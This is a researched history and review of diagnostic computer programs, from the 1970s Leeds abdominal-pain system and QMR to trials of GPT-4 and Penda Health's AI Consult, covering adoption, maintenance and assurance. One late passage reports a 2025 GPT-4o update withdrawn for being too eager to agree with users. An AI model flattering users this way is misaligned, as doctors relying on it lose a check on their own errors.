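### Abdominal pain in Leeds

De Dombal's team in Leeds chose sudden abdominal pain for their tests because it is common, a handful of diseases cause most of it, and an operation often reveals which one a patient has. Between January and December 1971 they followed 304 emergency patients on one surgical unit. For each patient, they gave the program the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in the later years of training, had recorded at the first examination. They did not show the program's diagnosis to the doctors on the ward.

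The program ranked the correct disease first in 91.8 percent of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent, registrars in 77.0 percent and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2 percent. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer, so the comparison, if anything, favored the senior doctors.

Appendicitis accounted for much of the difference. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no surgical cause. The senior doctors wrongly diagnosed it in 27 such patients. The team estimated that surgeons who always followed the program would have performed six unnecessary operations and delayed no necessary ones. The surgeons actually performed more than twenty unnecessary operations and kept six patients with appendicitis under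 observation for over eight hours.

This trial still tested only the program itself. The team continued it until August 1972, by which time it included 552 patients. Surprisingly, the later figures showed that the doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly while the trial ran. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial ended, the figures moved back toward their old levels.

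The improvement evidently depended on the trial and had not become a lasting skill. But in a trial of this kind, doctors also record the same findings for every patient, know that somebody will check their diagnoses, and may learn how they did. Any of these could have helped them without advice from a computer.

### The trial in eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues tested the Leeds program in eight British hospitals, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). Doctors filled in a standard form, and a small computer applied Bayes' theorem using data on 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. The researchers compared a baseline period before the system was installed with a test period afterwards.

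| | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise put the patient's life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
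| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (P = 0.34). The other improvements are too large to be explained so easily by chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused them. Hospitals may have been improving anyway, and doctors tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching. Adams and colleagues replied that the mix of patients stayed the same and that all the hospitals with a baseline showed similar trends.

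The accuracy figures have another weakness. The researchers counted the first diagnosis as correct if it matched the one at discharge. Many patients with abdominal pain never have an operation, so their discharge diagnosis depends on the judgment of a team that may have seen the computer's answer. Burst appendixes and unnecessary operations are better evidence because a surgeon can see both during surgery.

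The program was much less accurate than it had been in Leeds, where it scored 91.8 percent. Its most probable disease matched the final diagnosis in 68.2 percent of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Doctors often skipped it when the diagnosis seemed obvious, and counting those cases would raise its accuracy to just over 70 percent. The doctors who examined the patients and supplied the findings were also more junior than the registrars in the Leeds study. The program still used Bayes' theorem, so differences in the people and hospitals probably explain most of the drop.

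### What the computer added to the form

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to find out which part of the package was working by dividing 112 doctors into four groups. All the groups used the forms. One had nothing else, one also had the computer, one also received regular feedback on its performance, and one had both the computer and the feedback.

| Support for the doctor | First diagnosis correct |
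|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

A paper form listing questions that an inexperienced doctor might forget to ask produced the largest single gain, 11 percentage points. The computer added about 8 points and feedback at least 3 more. A regression analysis, however, estimated that the form and the computer contributed about equally. Adams and colleagues do not report assigning the doctors to groups at random, so part of these gains could reflect differences between the doctors in each group.

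The surgeon Graham Sutton thought the computer itself did not improve results. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), he reported on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of them, an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, and the doctors in 65 percent. He concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing abdominal pain. In his review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), he accepted that patients did better after the system was introduced, but attributed much of the effect to the forms and some to feedback.

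A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still catch some of the doctor's errors, so Sutton's accuracy figures do not show whether doctors diagnose better with the program. His explanation of the benefit has more support. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of help for doctors, using 12,506 patients at one hospital in London and one in Yorkshire. Doctors who had forms and the computer's advice did better than doctors with forms alone, which is evidence against Sutton. But doctors who had forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who received advice on each patient. This suggests that much of what the program offered was instruction that a doctor could learn before seeing the patient.

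Randomized trials from these years are scarce. The 2019 review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* includes one from Lithuania, published in 2002, of 80 patients with a suspected blockage of the small bowel. Doctors using a computer program were no more accurate than doctors using X-rays with a contrast dye, but they reached a diagnosis in about one hour instead of 16. Speed matters with a blocked bowel, but 80 patients are far too few to show whether the faster diagnosis prevented harm.

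### QMR and Iliad in the hands of doctors

General internal medicine was harder to study than abdominal pain because each disease is uncommon and the correct diagnosis may take weeks to emerge. In Pittsburgh in the late 1980s, Richard Bankowitz and his colleagues ran a consultation service in which physicians familiar with QMR used it on difficult cases for the ward teams. These were favorable conditions for the program, so the service could not show what ordinary doctors would gain from using it themselves. It also could not show how much of any benefit came from QMR rather than from having a second physician think about the case.

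Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, studied that last question with 216 people at three academic medical centers that had not developed either of the programs tested, QMR and Iliad. A third were faculty physicians, a third senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and a third final-year medical students. After training on one of the programs, each person worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote a ranked list of diagnoses, consulted the program, and then wrote a second list.

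The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 percent of the lists people made before the consultation and 45.4 percent of the lists they made afterward. This modest gain was the net result of changes in both directions. People added the correct diagnosis after the consultation in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. They corrected about 20 percent of their misses and abandoned about 15 percent of their correct answers.

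The experiment had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program. Doctors can change their diagnoses just by looking at a case again, so some of the gains and losses may not have been due to QMR or Iliad.

Students gained more from the program than residents and faculty did, though the difference was barely significant (P = 0.048). Perhaps students had more to gain, because a program is more likely to remind a student than a professor of a disease worth considering. The opposite result would also have been plausible, because it takes knowledge to pick the one good suggestion out of a long list.

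QMR also helped doctors more than Iliad did. It raised the quality score of their diagnosis lists by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for Iliad. Yet Iliad covered 920 diseases and gave a probability for each suggestion, while QMR covered 623 and still used INTERNIST-1's five-point scales. Berner and colleagues had earlier tested the programs' own suggestions, and neither program did better on every measure. Friedman and colleagues did not isolate why QMR helped more, but better coverage and a sounder formula evidently do not guarantee a more useful program.

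### Physicians with GPT-4

The same gap between a program and its users reappeared with language models. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and his colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work on written cases using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The cases came from the collection that Berner's group had used in 1994, which had never been made public, so they were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data.

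Graders scored the physicians on the diseases they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, which was not a significant difference. Physicians gained little from using GPT-4, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

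A second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without. Both trials used written cases and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A stronger model would give better advice, but doctors' willingness to accept it would still limit the gain.

### The Penda Health trial

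Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model during the visit and returns advice without the officer having to ask for it. This spares the officer from entering the findings a second time, as users of the older programs had to. The advice still depends on the officer finding the signs and writing them down.

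Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. After AI Consult checked her work, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," said Njeri, who credits the tool with making her act on what she had heard.

In an earlier study of 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, independent physicians who rated the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients recovered better. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. Their main measure was treatment failure within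 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officer did not. The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while a second had 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 45 percent to an increase of 8 percent, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

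Expert reviewers did prefer the notes of officers who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, these officers had 74 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The university center announced the results under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026).

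That headline matches the reviewers' ratings, but higher ratings are not the same as better care. AI Consult commented on the notes as the officers wrote them, so it may have improved the notes more than the decisions behind them. The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they counted. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or recognize malnutrition in children. They spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the model's running cost of 4 cents.

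Several features of the trial could have hidden a real benefit. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could exchange ideas. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, a practice that had improved diagnosis in the British hospitals without a computer. And a child with a heart defect like the one Njeri caught may still seem well only 14 days after an officer misses it.

### How to show that patients benefit

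Tests on written cases can show that doctors reason differently with a program, but not that it improves patients' health, because no patients are treated. Before-and-after studies can measure changes in patients' health but can't separate the program's effect from that of everything else that changed. A randomized trial that measures outcomes can show whether the program itself improves patients' health, but it has to be large.

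With the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of a bad outcome without and with the program. Suppose a program prevents one bad outcome in five. In Penda's clinics this would lower treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.6 percent, and a trial would need about 17,300 patients per group. For burst appendixes in the British hospitals, the same proportional benefit would lower the rate from 24 to 19.2 percent, and about 1,150 patients with appendicitis per group would be enough. A diagnostic program is therefore easiest to prove useful where errors are common and do visible damage within days.

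The choice of what to randomize also affects the size. If the same doctor sees some patients with the program and some without, lessons from the first carry over to the second. Adams and colleagues considered it unreasonable to randomize patients for this reason, since the doctor is the one the program is meant to change. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers instead. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of:

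1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike their results are. Penda's officers saw about 91 patients each. If ρ were only 0.01, the trial would need 1.9 times as many patients, or some 66,000 in total, about seven times the number it had. For deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer still, simulations for the trial team gave a figure of more than 100,000.

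Even a trial of that size would show only that the whole package works. To show that the program's advice helped, researchers would need a comparison group that had everything except the advice, such as the British doctors who had the forms but no computer.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Doctors who trust a program too much will accept its mistakes. In Friedman's experiment, doctors dropped 117 correct diagnoses, which is a sign of this, although they may have dropped some simply because they had second thoughts. Adams and colleagues worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, but reported that this did not seem to have happened. Their impression was that a few hostile doctors ignored it and the rest used it responsibly, but the trial did not measure how often doctors followed wrong advice.

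In Kenya the more common problem was that officers neglected good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. The experts judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

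The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At most 42 of those can have involved following bad advice, so nearly all the rest must have been failures to act fully on advice that was sound or at least harmless. Penda's officers resembled the doctor who accepts a small share of correct suggestions, and a more accurate model would help them little unless they also followed its advice more often.

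Doctors can also gradually lose skill when they rely on a program, and the loss appears only when they have to work without it. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers began using such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these patients before the change and 22.4 percent after it.

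A six-point drop among experienced doctors is worrying, but this was another before-and-after comparison. The patients examined without AI may have differed in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from working out which disease explains a set of findings.

Penda's earlier study points the other way. According to *Penda Health and OpenAI clinical copilot shows promising results*, clinicians who used AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests they were learning to avoid the errors it flagged. They may also have learned what to write to avoid triggering alerts. The British teaching package is stronger evidence that doctors can learn from a diagnostic program and apply what they learned without it, though the Leeds surgeons' improvement faded quickly.

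A tool that corrects a doctor's own diagnosis may preserve skill better than one that supplies the diagnosis first, because the doctor still has to attempt the case. No trial has compared the two for long enough to tell. Agweyu and colleagues call for research on which designs encourage clinicians to think critically. A randomized trial could measure the effect on skill at little extra cost by switching the program off at the end and comparing how well the two groups of doctors diagnose without it.

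## Putting a diagnostic program into use and keeping it current

Few doctors regularly used the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s. Articles about these programs often opened by admitting that none was in widespread use. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, agreed that no single program was widely used, but thought the remark gave a misleading picture of the field. MYCIN ended as a demonstration, but QMR and Intellipath went on sale, DXplain was still running in 2025, and a few narrower programs became part of a hospital's daily work.

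### What became of each program

MYCIN never entered routine care. Its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that the program was fully working and that a clinical test would have taken little extra effort, but they held back because they expected doctors to reject it. A doctor who wanted advice about an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. The research computer that ran MYCIN also slowed down when it was busy.

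Two of the project's physicians, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were also leaving Stanford just when MYCIN needed knowledge of more infections. Money for that work was hard to find because the program was already large and competent, and its builders wanted to start again with a better design. From late 1978, Stanford kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects.

INTERNIST-1 had few users because it ran on a Stanford computer, where an account required federal grant support. Miller printed the entire knowledge base, several hundred pages, for Myers every month. When the IBM PC appeared, Miller copied the files to his own machine and wrote programs to sort and display them. These programs grew into QMR.

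In 1990 Fred Masarie, who had written much of QMR with Miller, left the university and formed a company to sell it. A year or two later First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company. Gaspar and Ebell (1997), in *Software Reviews*, gave the price as $495 and rated the program "marginal to good". Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

DXplain has lasted the longest. Its developers started work in 1984 and released a version with about 500 diseases in 1986. From 1987, doctors around the country could dial in to a version with about 2,000 diseases, and since 1996 they have used it over the internet. Massachusetts General Hospital licenses it only to institutions such as hospitals and medical schools. The hospital reports that tens of thousands of doctors and students have used DXplain, and says its routine use is mainly for education.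 That total covers decades, so it does not show how many doctors now consult the program about their patients. But the hospital was still maintaining DXplain in 2025, when its developers tested it against ChatGPT and Gemini.

The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath in North America in 1988. It combined Pathfinder's reasoning with a videodisc of images, reference texts and a tool that wrote the pathologist's report. In 1990, Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues, in *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, expected systems of this kind to "generate a new standard in the practice of pathology". In 1992, about 200 pathologists were using Intellipath, and the team had built versions for ten other kinds of tissue or cell sample, including breast, bone and skin. Heckerman and colleagues called it a commercial success, which may be fair for such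 a specialized product, but 200 users did not make it a standard for the profession.

### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the lack of acceptance partly on the role early programs gave doctors. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor brings a case to the program, answers its questions and receives its conclusion. Shortliffe accepted the criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), although his own MYCIN worked this way. He wrote that the model wasted the doctor's skill at observing patients and gave the doctor too little control over how the program's knowledge was applied to the case.

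MYCIN asked all the questions, partly so that it would only have to interpret answers of one or two words. A doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for MYCIN to ask about it. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that let the doctor describe the patient first, but it never worked well enough to become part of the program.

In QMR, the doctor asked the questions. At its simplest, it was an electronic textbook that could show which diseases resemble acute gout, or which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. If the doctor entered a suspected diagnosis, QMR listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the ones worth checking next. Another function screened for complications, so entering "diabetes" brought up the signs of the eye and kidney diseases that diabetes can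 cause. These answers took a few seconds to a few minutes. Doctors could also still run a consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

This design required more of doctors than an oracle did, because they had to know which questions to ask instead of only answering the program's. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, the Pittsburgh group gave free copies of QMR to doctors who took a course lasting three half-days. The doctors arrived expecting functions that QMR did not have and unaware of many that it did. Even very capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration. They had to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller's hypothesis, which fits the demands of the design, is that First Databank's sales faltered because buyers did not get enough training.

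### Narrow programs that reached routine use

The programs that entered routine use suggest that doctors' lack of control was not the main obstacle to adoption. PUFF interpreted lung function tests, which measure how much air a patient can breathe and how fast. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues report in *PUFF* that the program was one of two medical AI systems in routine use by the end of the field's first decade, and that neither required a doctor to sit down and ask for advice.

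HELP, the computer system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, handled lung tests in a similar way. It took some measurements directly from the instrument, and staff typed in the rest. It then interpreted the results and produced a report for the patient's permanent record. Doctors had even less control over this process than over a MYCIN consultation, but it took none of their time, and they needed an interpretation of the test anyway.

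MYCIN's builders applied the same lesson in their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. They began in 1979 by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic, and they showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience until everyone was satisfied. The doctor used a 21-key pad to enter the patient's results on a screen that looked like the clinic's paper form. ONCOCIN worked out its recommendation while the doctor was typing, and the doctor could accept or change it. The clinic began using the program on a limited scale in May 1981.

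| Program | Source of the patient's data | Doctor's time per case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Doctor's answers to its questions | Up to 30 to 60 minutes | Demonstrations only after 1978 |
| INTERNIST-1 | Doctor's entries in a fixed vocabulary | 60 to 90 minutes | Research tool, rebuilt as QMR |
| ONCOCIN | Doctor's entries in place of a paper form | 5 to 7 minutes | Limited clinic use from 1981 |
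| PUFF | Lung function measurements | None for consultation | Routine use |

ONCOCIN took doctors five to seven minutes, about as long as they would have spent on the paper form, so it added little to their work. It also had an easier task than MYCIN or INTERNIST-1, because the builders could draw its knowledge from the written protocol for each cancer trial, which specified most of the treatment. PUFF had to interpret only one group of tests. The success of these programs therefore does not show that a general diagnostic program would have succeeded if it had fitted into doctors' work as easily.

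### Why so few doctors used the general programs

The time needed to enter findings convincingly explains why MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 did not come into routine use. This explanation is less convincing for QMR, which could answer a question in seconds and still failed to hold its market. Gaspar and Ebell found QMR easy to install and fairly simple to use, and it seldom failed to recognize a term they entered.

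A related problem was that the programs were separate from the patient's record, so doctors had to type in information that another computer already held. Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017), in *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, name this separation and poor usability as the main reasons diagnostic programs were still not widely used. But Intellipath and DXplain had users even though neither was part of the record. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, a 2006 study of junior doctors treating children, found that Isabel, another separate program, could improve diagnostic decisions in routine practice if the doctors could easily get to a computer. Integration makes a program more convenient, but these examples show that it is not essential in every setting.

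Specialists had rated MYCIN's advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own experts, so poor accuracy cannot explain what happened to it. Poor accuracy is a more plausible explanation for the programs that covered all of internal medicine. QMR put the correct disease among its top five suggestions in only about 40 percent of the Calgary cases, and a doctor who tries a program a few times and gets little from it may stop using it.

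The Calgary figures also suggest that a doctor would seldom benefit from QMR. Only 154 of the 1,144 patients screened qualified for the test, so QMR listed the right disease near the top for about one admission in 20. The doctors would have worked out many of those diagnoses without it. To gain from QMR even occasionally, a doctor would have had to consult it many times or know in advance which patients to use it for.

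Family practice offers even fewer opportunities. Gaspar and Ebell's review reports few occasions to use QMR during several weeks of testing. In 14 years of practice, the reviewer had never seen most of the diseases QMR suggested, and the program lacked some common skin, joint and gynecological conditions. MYCIN's builders had also faced weak demand, because most doctors were satisfied with their own antibiotic choices and saw no need for advice, although studies showed that doctors often chose poorly.

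Demand was stronger where doctors knew they needed help. General pathologists regularly send difficult lymph nodes to specialists, which costs money and delays the diagnosis. In one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists had to change as many as 65 percent of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. A surgeon may also need an answer while the patient is still under anesthesia, when there is no time to consult a specialist. Intellipath addressed this recurring need for its buyers. QMR's conference demonstrations were popular with doctors, but their popularity is weaker evidence of demand than use on a ward.

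There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept the programs out of use. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health* attributes the failure to put MYCIN into use to legal concerns and the time needed to enter data. But liability is not among the many reasons listed in the builders' own account. Developers did take the subject seriously, and Miller and two colleagues published an article on the ethical and legal issues in 1985. But liability did not stop First Databank or the American Society of Clinical Pathologists from selling diagnostic programs. Massachusetts General Hospital tells users of DXplain not to substitute it for their own judgment, which leaves the decision with the doctor.

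Lack of money hurt several projects, but it was not the only problem. Miller points out that research agencies stop paying once a program works, because they regard further development as routine. The project then needs support from its own institution, fees from users or a commercial buyer. Massachusetts General Hospital kept DXplain going. QMR depended on sales, and although it had a commercial owner for years, it did not attract enough lasting users.

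Weak demand and extra work together explain most of why doctors used some programs and not others, though no single explanation fits every program. A doctor will put up with an inconvenient program only if it often helps. PUFF and ONCOCIN needed little or no extra work, and Intellipath helped with cases that its users already found difficult. The general programs took effort to learn and helped most doctors only occasionally. This judgment rests on a handful of histories, and nobody ran an experiment that varied one factor at a time.

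### Keeping the knowledge current

Maintenance was a heavy burden, but it was not the reason MYCIN went unused, since the builders stopped work while its knowledge was still current. Within five years the program was out of date, because new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins had changed the treatment of several common infections and its knowledge base did not include them.

INTERNIST-1's knowledge aged slowly because it described diseases rather than treatments. Miller estimates that the best drugs for a condition change every few years, while the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3 percent a year. At that rate, half of a disease profile would change in roughly 23 to 69 years. Even this slow change meant a lot of work, because the knowledge base held about 600 profiles averaging 85 findings each, and 1 to 3 percent of that is roughly 500 to 1,500 entries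 a year.

The group added new facts as they appeared in the literature and also reviewed each disease from scratch every five to ten years. A new profile took two to four weeks. If every review took as long, a ten-year cycle for 600 diseases would require 60 reviews a year, or about 2.5 to 5 person-years annually. The whole project, including the original construction, took about 50 person-years between the early 1970s and 2010, or less than 1.5 a year. Most reviews must therefore have taken much less time than a new profile, or happened less often than planned.

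If developers add a new disease to a diagnostic program promptly, its description will be unreliable, but if they wait for good data, the program cannot diagnose the disease in the meantime. Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, first came to doctors' attention in 1976. The Pittsburgh group initially had only scattered case reports and used them to assemble a provisional profile. After larger studies of patients appeared in 1979 and 1980, Myers reviewed the disease again from the beginning.

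A new disease can also make existing entries wrong. If it shares a finding with known diseases, the evoking strengths that link the finding to those diseases should fall. Pathfinder's probabilities are easier to maintain in this respect, because the chance that a known disease produces a finding stays the same when doctors discover another disease. Only the prior probabilities have to change, to make room for the new one.

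**Revised classifications.** This advantage disappears when doctors redraw the boundaries between diseases, as they have often done with lymphomas. In 1994 an international group proposed a new classification that defined lymphomas by their immune markers and genetics as well as their appearance, and the World Health Organization adopted this approach in 2001. By 2022 pathologists had two competing classifications.

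Of Pathfinder's 62 diseases, 27 were lymphomas. The second version needed an average of about 1,200 probabilities per disease, and Nathwani judged about 220 of those himself. If a new classification splits one lymphoma into two, the expert has to decide which of the old probabilities apply to each new disease and estimate the rest again. Studies published before the split may not help, because their figures combine patients from both groups. The expert also has to reconsider the links to similar diseases and the harm that a wrong diagnosis would do.

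Miller found that knowledge of immunological, genetic and imaging tests changed fastest. Partial updates were risky because INTERNIST-1 lowered a disease's score when a patient had findings missing from its profile. If a new blood test was positive in two similar diseases but the group had added it to only one profile, a positive result in a patient with the other disease would lower the score of the correct diagnosis and raise the score of the wrong one. The group therefore checked every new finding against the profiles of other diseases.

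QMR's developers kept a record of about 2,000 test cases. Every two or three years, they reran all the textbook cases to check that recent changes had not made correct diagnoses wrong. Some errors still reached customers. Gaspar and Ebell found that QMR did not list a ruptured spleen among the complications of infectious mononucleosis, and that it displayed the billing code for a pancreatic cancer when they looked up gout.

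A knowledge base is harder to maintain when the reasons for its entries exist only in one person's memory. The Pittsburgh project survived the withdrawal of Myers, its main expert, because his profiles came from published articles, and Miller took over supervision in the 1990s. By then contributors used a program that stored the sources for each entry and a rating of how well each source supported it, so a successor could check an entry without having known its author. If an article reported a finding in 15 of 31 patients, the program stored those numbers and combined them with figures from other articles to suggest a frequency.

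Evoking strengths were harder to pass on because they relied more on judgment. Pathfinder had this difficulty throughout, since its probabilities came mostly from Nathwani's experience. Another pathologist could replace his estimates but could not look up his reasons for them. MYCIN's builders faced the problem earlier than either group, when they lost two of their physicians before the knowledge base was complete.

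### Reaching clinicians and patients in 2026

Language models remove much of the work of entering findings. INTERNIST-1 accepted only its own exact wording. QMR, as Myers explains, also accepted abbreviations such as PAI ABD RUQ for pain in the upper right of the abdomen. A language model can read the doctor's notes as written. The 2026 review *A roadmap for medical large language models* names the ability to process ordinary clinical language as a main difference between language models and the earlier rule-based systems.

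Language models could also make an old program easier to use. Mass General Brigham reports early work suggesting that a language model could extract the findings from a doctor's notes and pass them to DXplain, which would rank the diseases. Doctors would no longer have to search among some 5,000 terms. But DXplain's ranking would depend on accurate extraction. If the language model missed the "no" in "no fever", DXplain would rank diseases using a false finding.

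Connecting the program to the patient's record removes more of the work, and some companies now offer this directly to patients. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* reported in February 2026 that American subscribers to two of Anthropic's paid plans could give Claude access to their laboratory results and health records. Claude can then summarize their medical history, explain test results and suggest questions for an appointment. OpenAI has launched a similar feature for ChatGPT in the United States. The Cancer Letter's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to analyze medical records* described it as open to only a small group of users at first.

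These services reach people who were deliberately kept from using the older programs. DXplain is available only through institutions, and QMR's design relied on a doctor to dismiss poor suggestions. A patient reading an explanation of a test result may not be able to tell whether it is wrong. Patients may also have a stronger reason than doctors to use such a service, especially if they cannot get an appointment. Massachusetts is so short of primary care doctors that some patients wait a year or more to see one. Mass General Brigham introduced an AI-supported service in September 2025 in response to the shortage.

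Maintenance has also changed, since nobody has to edit thousands of disease profiles by hand and a new language model may bring the medical knowledge up to date all at once. But a hospital or clinic can no longer correct a single fact without affecting others. When Myers changed one profile, he knew what he had changed and could run his stored cases again. When a company updates a language model, the model's answers on any subject may change, and a clinic may not know until the answers look different.

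An update can make a model less useful for diagnosis even if its medical knowledge stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to agree with users. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs a program that will disagree when the first opinion is wrong, and an overly agreeable model could be worse at catching the doctor's mistakes.

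Companies also retire old models. Penda's trial tested AI Consult with GPT-4o, so a clinic that moves to a newer model will be using a combination the trial did not study. The new model may well be better, but the clinic cannot assume its doctors will respond to the advice in the same way. A doctor who owned QMR could keep running it on an office computer after First Databank stopped selling it, although its knowledge would slowly go out of date. But when a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own computers, every clinic using it has to replace it by the same date.

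## Assuring a diagnostic AI system before and after release

Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a stated use. A hospital needs this assurance when it buys a diagnostic program, and again whenever the supplier changes the model. The work starts with a written statement of what the system is for and continues as long as anyone uses it.

### Stating the intended use

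INTERNIST-1's 58 percent accuracy applied only to patients whose diseases were in its knowledge base. A buyer therefore needs to know who should use a system, for which patients and at what point in an illness, and which diseases it does not cover. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe the patients in their tests.

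A language model has no list of diseases, so nobody can look up which ones it doesn't cover. The hospital can collect cases outside the intended use, such as children's cases if the system is for adults, and test the system on them. If the system gives confident diagnoses for these patients instead of declining, it has failed this step.

### Testing on local patients

QMR did much better on published teaching cases than on ordinary hospital patients. A hospital should therefore test a system on its own consecutive patients, using only what a doctor would know when consulting it. The warning signs are a score well below the developer's and large differences between sites.

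Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it in this way. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had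 the condition.

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled results from 11 sites and found an average of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

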